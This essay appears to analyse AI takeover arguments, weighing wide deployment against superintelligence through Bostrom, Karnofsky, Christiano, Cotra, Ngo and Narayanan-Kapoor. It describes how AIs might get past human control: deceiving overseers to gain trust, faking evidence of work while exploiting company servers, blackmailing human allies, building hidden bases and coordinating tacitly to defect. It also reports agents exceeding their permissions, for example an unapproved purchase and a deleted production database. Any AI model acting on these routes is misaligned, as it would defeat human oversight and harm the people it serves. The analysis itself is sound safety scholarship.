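# Wide deployment as a substitute for superhuman capability in AI takeover arguments

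## What it means for reach to stand in for superior intelligence

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. Philosophers and AI researchers who worry about takeover have mostly imagined a system far more intelligent than any human. Others argue that a model of roughly human ability could gain comparable leverage if people installed it almost everywhere, let it handle money, code and official business, and came to rely on it. Critics respond that access spread across thousands of workplaces gives the model little power unless its copies can act together on a good plan.

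Deployment can give a model advantages that don't depend on its intelligence. Suppose one model works in three places. At a bank, it checks suppliers' invoices and releases payments under a set limit. At a software firm, it writes code and merges routine changes, which go out to customers with the next update. At a ministry, it sorts applications and drafts the briefings that officials read before they decide. Now suppose an equally able model is outside all three, with only an internet connection. To take the bank's money, it has to steal a password or fool a clerk. The deployed model already has the login, its payments look like the others it made that morning, and it has seen which ones the auditors query. At the ministry, nobody finds it odd to get a briefing from the model, because it always drafts them.

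Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considered this kind of insider in its February 2026 sabotage risk report. It defined sabotage as a model using powerful affordances within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. But each insider's position is narrow. The copy in the bank cannot touch the software firm's code, may have no information about the ministry's copy, and loses its access when somebody revokes its credentials. The dispute is over whether a great many narrow positions could add up to control.

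### The basic terms

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The term covers mundane failures as well as sinister ones. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe a system trained on a boat-racing game and rewarded for in-game points. It steered in circles collecting points instead of trying to win. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as ASIS International quotes it, also includes goals that conflict with the intentions of society more broadly. Under that definition, a model could serve its user perfectly and still be misaligned.

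An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task, memory and permissions. The bank, the firm and the ministry each run instances of the same model, perhaps hundreds of them. An affordance is an action that an instance can take, such as spending money or changing code. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes what a system has the means to do from what it is authorised to do. For example, a model may be able to open a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish any. The distinction matters because some limits on what a model may do exist only as instructions to it. OpenAI's agent Operator once bought something after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases.

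Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning. A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to defeat all opposition and keep control.

### The older argument: ability first, access afterwards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the older argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that people dominate the planet because their brains have a slightly larger set of faculties than other animals' brains, which lets them build up knowledge from one generation to the next. An entity with a much bigger advantage could learn, invent and plan faster than everyone else.

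Bostrom breaks that advantage into six "cognitive superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the book, describes a superpower as a skill that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

The takeover then runs through four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself a little. Second, it becomes better at AI design than they are, and its abilities increase rapidly. Third, it prepares in secret, hiding how capable it has become. Fourth, when it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, perhaps with a weapon it has invented. The AI gains access to the outside world only in the third phase, by using its superpowers to persuade a gatekeeper to connect it to the internet, hack its way out, or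 earn money and hire people.

In Bostrom's account, a superintelligence needs very little access to the world. In a scenario he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI works out how to design useful proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and finds one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Bostrom considers trends that would give an AI more means to act, including military drones, automated laboratories and electronic payments, but doubts that any of them makes a difference: "A superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands." People who argue from reach think that wide deployment could partly make up for a model's lesser intelligence.

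Bostrom also allows in his book that a large enough population of human-like minds might have the economic superpower but lack the strategic one. That possibility is a problem for arguments that base a takeover on wide deployment.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in Grace's notes, objected to inferring power from intelligence. He pointed out that brain size grew much more before humans appeared than in the final increase that produced them, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. If he is right, something besides ability helps decide who ends up in charge. Position and access are candidates, though Davis's point doesn't show that they would be enough.

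The older argument, in which AI takes over through superior intelligence, is still the more common one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, counted 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers, in which misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity, and another six in which the gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an AI that, being "far cleverer than we are", persuades people to leave it plugged in. Bales and colleagues describe two other routes to power alongside this one. AI systems could become very numerous and cooperate, or people could hand power to them because they are useful. The argument from reach combines those two routes.

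### Four parts of a deployment footprint

A model's deployment footprint is how widely people use it, what they permit it to do, how hard it would be to remove, and how much of all this is concentrated in one model. A model can score high on one of these and close to zero on another.

The number of instances determines how much they can do at once, but not what any single instance can do. That depends on its permissions, meaning the actions it can take without a person's approval and the setting in which it takes them. Stix and colleagues compare a model that transliterates archive documents for an army with one that works inside the same army's targeting system, where the stakes are very different.

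How much people lose by switching the model off depends on whether they can manage without it. A firm with a second supplier may lose an afternoon's work, while patients may die at a hospital whose staff no longer remember the old procedure. Such losses are central to accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions come to depend on AI, without a sudden seizure of power.

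Concentration is the share of the work done by a single model. If a million agents all run on one model, they all share any bad tendency left over from training, whereas agents spread across forty models would have forty different sets of flaws.

A huge user count is poor evidence of power, and so is an alarming permission held by one instance. A chat assistant with a billion users and no tools runs as an enormous number of instances of one model, but it can only produce text, so it can affect the world only by persuading people to act. A slight slant repeated across a billion conversations might matter a good deal, but the company could still withdraw the model within hours, which would annoy users without depriving them of anything essential. A single agent that can release payments of up to $50,000 a day, by contrast, can transfer money without anyone else acting, but the most it can do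 is cost its employer that amount each day until someone looks at the account.

If the same payment agent runs in 10,000 firms and can reach an average of $50,000 a day in each, it can reach $500 million a day in total. Much of the appeal of the argument from reach comes from calculations like this, which don't account for whether the 10,000 instances would ever act on the same day for the same purpose.

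### Three claims of different strength

"Deployment can substitute for superintelligence" may mean any of three things, and people slide between them.

The replacement claim is that a model no better at planning than a capable person could take over if it had enough instances and permissions, and if people depended on it enough. Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that human-level AIs could win through numbers and resources, though he assumes they are coordinated from the start.

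The more modest discount claim is that wide deployment lowers the ability a takeover needs. A model that already works inside a bank can do without a hacking superpower, though it may still have to outplan the people who watch it. Bostrom's reasoning lends this some support, because the ability an agent needs depends on the opposition it meets. Bostrom argues that a patient, unified agent with no opponents could colonise much of the accessible universe starting from no more than humanity's present abilities. If wide deployment weakens the opposition, say because the opponents rely on the model for their own work, the required ability falls, though Bostrom offers no way to calculate by how much.

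The harm claim is only that a larger footprint makes damage easier to cause and greater in scale, which hardly anyone would dispute. For example, a mistake by a model that controls payments does more damage than the same mistake by a model that only chats.

Different evidence bears on each of these claims. Showing that some unavoidable step needs superhuman skill would refute the replacement claim but not the discount claim. Wide deployment almost certainly reduces the ability required by at least a little, so the discount claim is only worth arguing over once its defender specifies what ability is still required. A record of expensive accidents, however long, supports only the harm claim.

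### Serious harm and takeover

That last confusion is common enough that a scale of severity is useful. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, and judged 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They sorted outcomes into three degrees of loss of control. A "Deviation" does some harm and is easy to contain. Examples include Operator's unwanted purchase and a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost, and eight of the 12 scenarios fall there. The other four are "Strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. The threshold between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from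 a US government threshold for national-level events.

The 10,000 payment agents would cross that line on their third day if every dollar were lost. That would be a national emergency but not a takeover, because people would still be able to decide what happened next. Banks would freeze accounts, and firms would remove the model.

The scale is a rough tool for this purpose. Stix and colleagues used one economic estimate for both the severity of an event and its persistence, so their chart cannot represent a loss that is economically small but permanent. They also left human disempowerment out of scope, though a takeover could leave people alive and comfortable but with no say in the future. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), calls that condition disenfranchisement and distinguishes it from domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, and from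 incapacitation, in which people lose the means to build decent lives. AI systems could gain a lot of power without causing any of the three, so the step from AI power to human disempowerment needs its own argument. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative.

Not every misaligned model that seeks power seeks enough to take over. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Scheming AIs* that an AI might only want to escape onto the internet for more freedom and resources. Such an escape would be serious, but it would be weak evidence that takeover was near.

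### What a full argument has to show

Bales and colleagues divide the general case for AI catastrophe into four questions: why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why people would deploy such systems. The dispute about reach mostly concerns how they would get power. A complete argument for takeover by a widely deployed model of roughly human ability needs five things.

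1. A motive. The model has to want power, or want something for which power is useful. Both sides of the dispute can grant this and still disagree about everything else, so it is taken as given.
2. Access. Instances must hold affordances that matter, in enough important places, without a person's approval in the way.
3. Coordination. The instances have to act together, either by exchanging messages (explicit coordination) or because each predicts what the others will do (tacit coordination). Correlated behaviour, in which instances do the same thing because they share weights or meet the same conditions, is easier to get and may not be enough. Ten thousand agents making the same error on the same morning are not carrying out a plan. Bales thinks that numerous, capable and embedded AI systems might be able to seize further power, "at least if they could coordinate".
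4. Adequate planning. Somebody has to choose the order of the moves, keep them secret and adjust when one fails, against opponents who have AI of their own.
5. Survival of the human response. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect people to use whatever power they have to disable or correct misaligned systems. The takeover has to outlast that effort and leave people unable to try again.

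In Bostrom's story, superintelligence supplies everything a takeover needs except the motive. The AI talks or hacks its way to access, has no coalition to hold together because it is a single agent, plans better than its opponents, and strikes with technology they cannot counter. Wide deployment supplies access directly. It also hinders the human response, since people hesitate to switch off systems they depend on. It does not by itself supply coordination or planning, so a model with human-level ability would have to get those some other way.

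## The argument that human-level AIs could win through numbers and access

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, assumes that people, for "some weird reason", keep building AI systems that can research and plan about as well as humans and that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the reason for later essays. He claims that if such systems existed and tried to win, they could defeat the combined forces of the whole world. By defeat he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

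His argument has six steps.

1. A developer builds an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer. Karnofsky puts this around 2036.
2. Such a system costs far more to train than to run, so its developer can immediately run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Their number could reach billions.
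4. Each copy has the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader, and together they build an economy at least as big as the human one.
5. They get hold of property and servers that people cannot shut down.
6. From there they build or capture enough military power to defeat everyone else.

The argument doesn't require any single copy to be smarter than an able professional. In Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky said that the entire case for extreme concern holds even if AI never becomes smarter than a human. He was comparing AI with the most capable humans, though, and he added that AI would be a lot less frightening without very rapid progress. He thinks human-level ability would be enough for a takeover, but he pictured only months or years between near-human systems and far more powerful ones.

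### Where 300 million copies come from

Training a model takes a certain total number of arithmetic operations, and running a copy uses operations at a certain rate. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 per second for each copy. Dividing one by the other gives the running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year lasts about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds of running time comes to some 317 million years, enough to run roughly 300 million copies of a human-level AI for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

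Both inputs draw on a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, usually called *Biological Anchors*, which estimates the computing power that transformative AI would need. Karnofsky notes that neither is her central figure. The computing power he assumes for running each copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but well within her error bars. His training figure is about ten times the computing power that she expected to be available in 2036. Each choice multiplies the number of copies by about ten. With 10^29 for training and 10^15 for running each copy, the number falls to about 3 million, roughly the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central assumptions, taken together, would give more copies than his. Presumably this is because they make the system harder to train, so whoever finally succeeds has more computing power. The takeover would also come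 later.

Running the copies "for a year" also assumes that the developer spreads the operations over a year. A developer who did the training in 100 days could do as many operations again in the next 100 days, enough to run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Doing 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of a year's world output, so the calculation depends on hardware getting much cheaper.

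A more recent estimate is smaller but concerns a much nearer date. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, given the computing clusters projected for about 2027. He expects each copy to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, one million copies would do the thinking of 10 to 100 million people, a range that includes the 50 million inhabitants of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. But he stipulates that its inhabitants are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can collaborate as people do. His estimate therefore supports Karnofsky on numbers, but not the claim that AIs of ordinary ability could take over.

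### Whether the headcount matters

Having many copies may support the argument less than it seems to. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would have to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and stop people from undoing one another's work. Analysts and engineers are harder to direct in large numbers than drones watching a city. Coordination would be less of a problem for research that splits neatly into separate pieces, and AI managers could perhaps direct AI workers. Turning ideas into resources also takes time. A new drug has typically taken 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to market, while the first developer of human-level AI might keep its lead for only six months to two years.

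Trading, one of Karnofsky's suggested sources of money, scales badly too, because a hundred million equally good traders would mostly compete with one another. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an essay about a single AI of roughly human ability, makes a broader version of this point. People and other AI systems take most opportunities as they appear, so an AI that started an online business would probably earn no more than average. It would also have trouble surviving after a takeover, since somebody has to keep the power on and replace broken hard drives. Copying helps most with fragility, because although deleting one AI's files is easier than killing a person, it achieves little once the AI has copied itself elsewhere.

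A much smaller population of AIs might be enough to take over if it were in the right places, and governments might put it there. A state that treated human-level AI as a strategic asset would probably run it at hardened sites with their own power supply. Misaligned copies would then start out with the protected base that they build for themselves in Karnofsky's scenario. His conclusion could still hold, but it would depend more on the AIs' location and less on their numbers.

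### Bodies, plugs and safe property

Karnofsky answers the objection that software has no body by arguing that it can recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. Amodei adds that AIs could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and that people often act on behalf of someone they have never met. These replies are convincing as arguments that AIs could do harm. Holding territory and running power stations for years is harder, and would take either many robots or human helpers who stay loyal.

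A more serious problem for the AIs is that people could switch them off, which Karnofsky discusses in an appendix. In his main scenario, companies spread AI through the economy because it is profitable. Apart from scattered incidents, the AIs behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. They can't simply rebel, because people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. So they need an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories.

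He describes several ways the AIs could get a headquarters. They could win human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere offers of better treatment under AI rule. Those allies could make money from trading strategies and inventions the AIs gave them, then rent servers and buy land, so that on paper the headquarters belonged to people. AIs already running on a company's servers could exploit security holes and fake the evidence of their work, so that the company believed they were developing profitable projects while they used the servers for another purpose. If AIs already operated enough drones and other weapons, they could defend a site outright or strike a deal with a government.

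From the first site, the AIs could buy more property, spread across hidden locations and get factories to build robots with back doors. People might hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today, especially while the AIs' aims remained unclear. When the AIs acted, other AIs around the world would join them. People could shut down any AIs they caught, but would get little use out of their own servers and robots in the meantime.

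Wide deployment helps the AIs at nearly every point in this story, because AIs with jobs already have servers, accounts and human contacts. But Karnofsky doesn't treat it as necessary in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thinks a world where people hold back and create only a few AIs would be in many ways more dangerous. Spare computing power would be abundant, and a single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself, hire a few people and grow with little competition. This argument relies on numbers but starts with almost no deployment, so it doesn't support the claim that wide deployment can substitute for intelligence.

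Karnofsky discusses how the AIs would coordinate in a single note, where he writes that he won't go into detail but that AIs have many options, such as opening email accounts and emailing each other. Email would let them communicate, but AIs that work for rival companies would still have to agree on a plan, judge which of the others are sincere and keep anyone else from reading the messages. When he replies to people who expect competing AIs to balance one another, he again assumes that the AIs are willing to coordinate.

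### Failures that arrive together

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how AIs might move against people at the same time without having conspired. Part I covers a slow loss of human influence, and part II covers a sudden breakdown.

The breakdown begins with training, which tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these will belong to systems that seek influence, which score well because doing good work gets them trusted with more. Christiano doesn't claim to know how common such systems would be. Once they exist, they are hard to weed out, because favouring systems that seem straightforward also favours those that are good at appearing straightforward.

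In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems at first make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears. People recognise the danger but can't tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive. Meanwhile society becomes so dependent on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off the first failures. These put other systems in unfamiliar conditions, so more of them fail, and frightened people add to the disorder. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people cannot get rid of. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order one day and find that it has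 no effect.

Christiano conflates correlated malfunction with strategic behaviour here. Thousands of systems may malfunction in the same way when they meet conditions unlike their training. This correlated behaviour, by itself, causes damage but leaves nobody in control. A system behaves strategically if it notices that people are losing control and takes advantage of it. If it acts because it expects other systems to do the same, that is tacit coordination. A takeover needs at least some systems to behave strategically, because a system that is only malfunctioning isn't trying to keep control.

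In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo, later first author on *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He noted that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at the same moment, but that this doesn't make it likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, responded with the example of China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. Dai suspected that most leaders today don't launch coups because doing so would gain them nothing they want. Ngo later became less confident in the scenario because he thought it was too vague about whether AIs would need control of armies or infrastructure, and about how well they would have to cooperate to stop people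 from defeating them one at a time.

In his later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano came closer to an answer. He imagines AIs that run warehouses and investment firms, write most code, would fight any war, and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. An AI that rebels alone fails because the others stop or report it. Each AI therefore does best by doing what it expects the others to do, whether that is behaving or joining a takeover. Either pattern can sustain itself, as in a human revolt or coup.

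Suppose a system values joining a successful takeover at g, joining a failed one at −c, and staying out at zero either way. It should join only if it puts the chance of success above c/(g + c). If failure would be nine times as bad for it as success would be good, it has to be more than 90% sure of success. A war that distracts people raises the estimated chance for every system at once. Visible defections and messages urging others to join raise it further. A larger AI footprint also raises it, because fewer systems then need to defect for the attempt to succeed.

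This is a real argument for coordination, but the systems would have to judge one another's intentions correctly, without practice and with everything at stake. Christiano called such outcomes fairly plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent. He also thought oversight could backfire, because systems punished for each small misdeed may learn to wait for a chance at a bigger one.

Wide deployment gives the AIs in these arguments their access and much of their protection from human correction. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they won't be able to undo this, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it. But he doesn't only consider human-level AIs. His *What failure looks like* describes influence-seeking AIs that escape detection once they can outthink whatever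 is looking for them.

### Christiano's warning in Toronto

On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" on Earth and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview published a week later, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

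This scenario differs from the one in his 2019 account. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of agents inside an AI company becomes a rogue deployment, meaning it runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government.

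These AIs are as numerous as those Karnofsky imagined, but they are cleverer than their opponents and seize their access instead of receiving it from employers such as banks or ministries. Christiano had allowed for this in *What failure looks like*, where he wrote that faster AI progress makes broad deployment less likely, and that with fast enough progress the same problems would arise inside a laboratory. His warning is therefore poor support for the argument that wide deployment can substitute for superhuman ability, because if he is right about how pace affects deployment, superior ability could arrive before any model is deployed widely enough.

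### Deployment that the model helps to bring about

Cotra's own takeover scenario, in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, gives deployment a larger role. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of computer work, using human feedback and other measures of success. Magma is racing its rivals and takes only obvious safety precautions that don't slow it down much. Its human judges make mistakes, so Alex scores higher by doing what they will approve of than by being consistently honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on research and development, including AI research, and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. At that point the copies no longer have to please their judges, and they could seize control of the process that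 assigns their rewards, or pursue some other aim they picked up in training, and keep people from correcting them.

Cotra provides the motive that Karnofsky leaves out, and because the workers are copies of one model, there is some reason to expect them to share it. They could share it without having a joint plan, since copies that each want a high score on their own task might just as easily compete. In her story, deployment in research matters most. The copies win partly because people cannot keep up with their discoveries, which makes it hard to count this as a takeover by AI of merely human ability.

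A misaligned model might work towards its own wide deployment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al.) argues that a model with long-term aims would see that scoring well in training leads people to trust it and run more copies of it, which would leave it better placed to pursue those aims later.

Ngo and his co-authors then sketch two routes to power. In one, AI assistants manipulate their users emotionally, feed them slanted information and take over more and more of their decisions, until the assistants in effect control large companies or other influential organisations. This route depends on wide deployment and could begin with fairly ordinary abilities. The paper's early evidence for it is slight. Many users of the chatbot Replika felt romantically attached to it, but that doesn't show that people would let a chatbot run a company. In the other route, AIs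 design new weapons, get into factories by hacking or persuasion, and use the weapons to threaten or attack people. This route needs great ability but little deployment. The paper's example is a drug-discovery system that researchers repurposed to design toxins.

Ngo and his co-authors reason that AIs of human ability should be able to collude in some ways, because people often do. They cite an experiment in which language models playing characters in a simulated community coordinated as a by-product of their roles, though for friendly purposes. But several of the conditions they expect would hide collusion from people require more than human ability, such as AIs acting too fast for anyone to track or doing AI research much faster than humans can.

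### One AI, a group, or many acting separately

Carlsmith's 2024 essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* sorts decisive strategic advantages by how many AIs have to act and whether they must act together. An advantage is unilateral if one AI could take over without help from other AIs. It is a coordination advantage if a group of AIs could take over by working together, and could coordinate if they tried. It is a correlation advantage if AIs that each sought power would together disempower humanity without coordinating, which might happen over a short or long period.

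Bostrom's self-improving AI has a unilateral advantage. Karnofsky's AIs would need a coordination advantage. He explains why they would win if they worked together, but he assumes they could arrange to do so. Christiano's cascade of failures comes closest to a correlation advantage over a short period, but in his talk the systems coordinate tacitly by watching for one another's defections.

The less AIs coordinate, the more it matters how widely they are deployed. A lone superintelligence could start from one computer. A coordinated group can move money and effort to wherever its plan needs them, so a modest set of positions might be enough. AIs that act separately can't fill gaps in each other's access, so the positions they already hold must be enough to disempower people. The 10,000 payment agents described earlier would fall far short of disempowering people even if they all emptied their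 accounts on the same morning.

Instances are harder to count. If all 10,000 payment agents run the same model with the same aims, they could count as one AI or as 10,000. Counting them as one would make any advantage they had unilateral by definition, and would hide the question of how they come to act together. Each has its own task, memory and permissions, so it makes more sense to count them separately and ask what connects them.

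### Which steps each argument supports

Cotra argues that misaligned models would seek power, as do Ngo et al. Christiano argues that this is plausible, and Karnofsky assumes that they would.

| Argument | Access | Coordination | Planning | Surviving the human response | Reliance on footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Argued: wide use, allies, rented servers | Assumed | Assumed, at human level | Argued: protected property and servers | Helpful, not required |
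| *What failure looks like* and Christiano's later talk | Assumed as the setting | Partly argued: shared incentives and shocks | Partly assumed: AIs outthink their monitors | Argued: people depend on automation | Heavy |
| Christiano's 2026 scenario | AIs seize it | One swarm acts together | Rests on superhuman ability | Rests on superhuman ability and numbers | Slight |
| Cotra's 2022 scenario | Assumed: the developer grants it | Partly supported: copies share their training | Rests on growing ability | Argued: people can no longer follow events | Moderate, mainly in research |
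| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | Argued: trust and delegation, or hacking | Argued by analogy with human collusion | Assumed | Sketched only | Heavy for assistants, slight for weapons |

Planning gets the least support. Only Karnofsky relies throughout on AIs no more able than people, and he expects their numbers to make up for any weakness in their strategy. The others mostly give AIs superhuman ability when explaining how they would outmanoeuvre humanity. The claim that reach and numbers could replace superintelligence therefore depends heavily on coordination. Karnofsky assumes that AIs would coordinate, while Christiano argues for it with a model in which obedience may hold when a joint takeover would be hard but becomes very unstable when it would be easy.

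## The argument that access without coordination gives little power

Critics of the argument from reach mostly accept that AI will spread through the economy, but they doubt that access to many separate systems would give it much power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people can let AI become very capable as long as they control how much power it gets.

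### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the word "intelligence" because they think it blurs capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools. In the usual story about AI, growing capability brings power, and power leads to loss of control. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to give up on blocking the first step and work on the second, by trying to make even an extremely powerful AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but they want to block the first step by stopping capable systems from becoming powerful.

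Their methods come mostly from older branches of engineering. They recommend "least privilege", the security rule that a user gets only the access a task requires, together with audits, live monitoring, reversible actions and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a preset limit. They prefer these to having a person approve every action, because that person would start approving without checking, or the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor. A bank could follow this advice without knowing the model's goals. It might let its invoice agent pay only known suppliers, halt all payments if the day's total jumped, and keep the ability to recall a payment for some hours.

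In the argument from reach, people take the same first step on the AI's behalf, turning its capability into power by deploying it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be more careful, and to give a system consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owner would shut it down and redesign it.

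That is a good answer to an AI that takes orders too literally, but it works less well against one that behaves well to gain trust, like Alex in Cotra's story, because it passes each test and gets more access each time. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it. Catching deception should be easier with a model of ordinary human ability than with a superintelligence.

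They concede that an agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data. They reply that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than AI accidents, and that the remedy is decentralisation. In saying so, they come close to granting that the scale of deployment matters. They also leave military AI out of the essay, although military power is the last step in Karnofsky's argument.

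Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the word fits a technology that could take most decisions out of the hands of someone like Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions, or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor have since explained, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that they never meant "mundane or predictable". The narrower disagreement that bears on takeover is whether organisations will keep an AI's permissions limited.

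### Permissions are narrow and revocable

People can cancel the credentials of an instance that misbehaves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree that this is often practical and effective in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI failures might or might not grow into permanent catastrophe. They add that it depends on people noticing the danger in time, tracing it to machines they can reach, and stopping those machines without causing something worse.

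Wide deployment can make an AI system harder to restrict and to shut down. Operators tend to widen a system's access over time because that makes it more useful, so its limits at launch are poor evidence of its limits two years later. A system may also have more technical access than anyone has authorised. If several instances feed their outputs into other automated processes, stopping one may leave the rest running. An organisation can also keep the legal right to switch a system off but have no other way to do the work.

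Permissions may be wider and harder to cancel than they look on paper, but many narrow permissions don't necessarily add up to a broad one. Ten thousand AI agents that can pay invoices would still need a different sort of access to influence the police or the power grid. They could try to buy that access or persuade somebody to provide it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI could gain much power through persuasion. They predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They also think the existing tests of AI persuasion show little, because some only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but the AIs' human allies in Karnofsky's scenario don't have to act against their own interests. The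 AIs offer them money and better treatment under the new regime, and some people would accept that offer no matter who made it.

### Each instance sees only its own task

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it could matter that the copy at the bank may know nothing of the copy at the ministry. Suppose a takeover needs ten roles, with one instance in each, and each instance acts with probability one half. If the instances decide independently, the chance that all ten act is

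(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

If ten instances each have a 50% chance of acting and are perfectly correlated, there is a 50% chance that all ten act and a 50% chance that none does. The average number that act is five, the same as if they were independent. Correlation doesn't make any instance more likely to act, but it eliminates partial attempts. With independent instances, some but not all act 99.8% of the time, and those that act expose themselves without succeeding.

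Even weak correlation would make joint action much more likely. If there were a 20% chance that the instances all made the same choice, and they otherwise decided independently, all ten would act about 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as with full independence.

The example leaves out the spare instances that wide deployment provides. Suppose five instances could fill each role instead of one, and all fifty decide independently. A role goes unfilled only if all five of its instances hold back, which happens one time in 32. The chance that every role is filled is then (31/32)^10, or 73%. This is probably the best mathematical argument for reach, because the spares raise the chance from 0.1% to 73% without any coordination. But it relies on each instance being fairly likely to act. If each acts with probability one tenth, the chance with five instances per role falls to about one in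 7,500, while perfectly correlated instances would still have a 10% chance.

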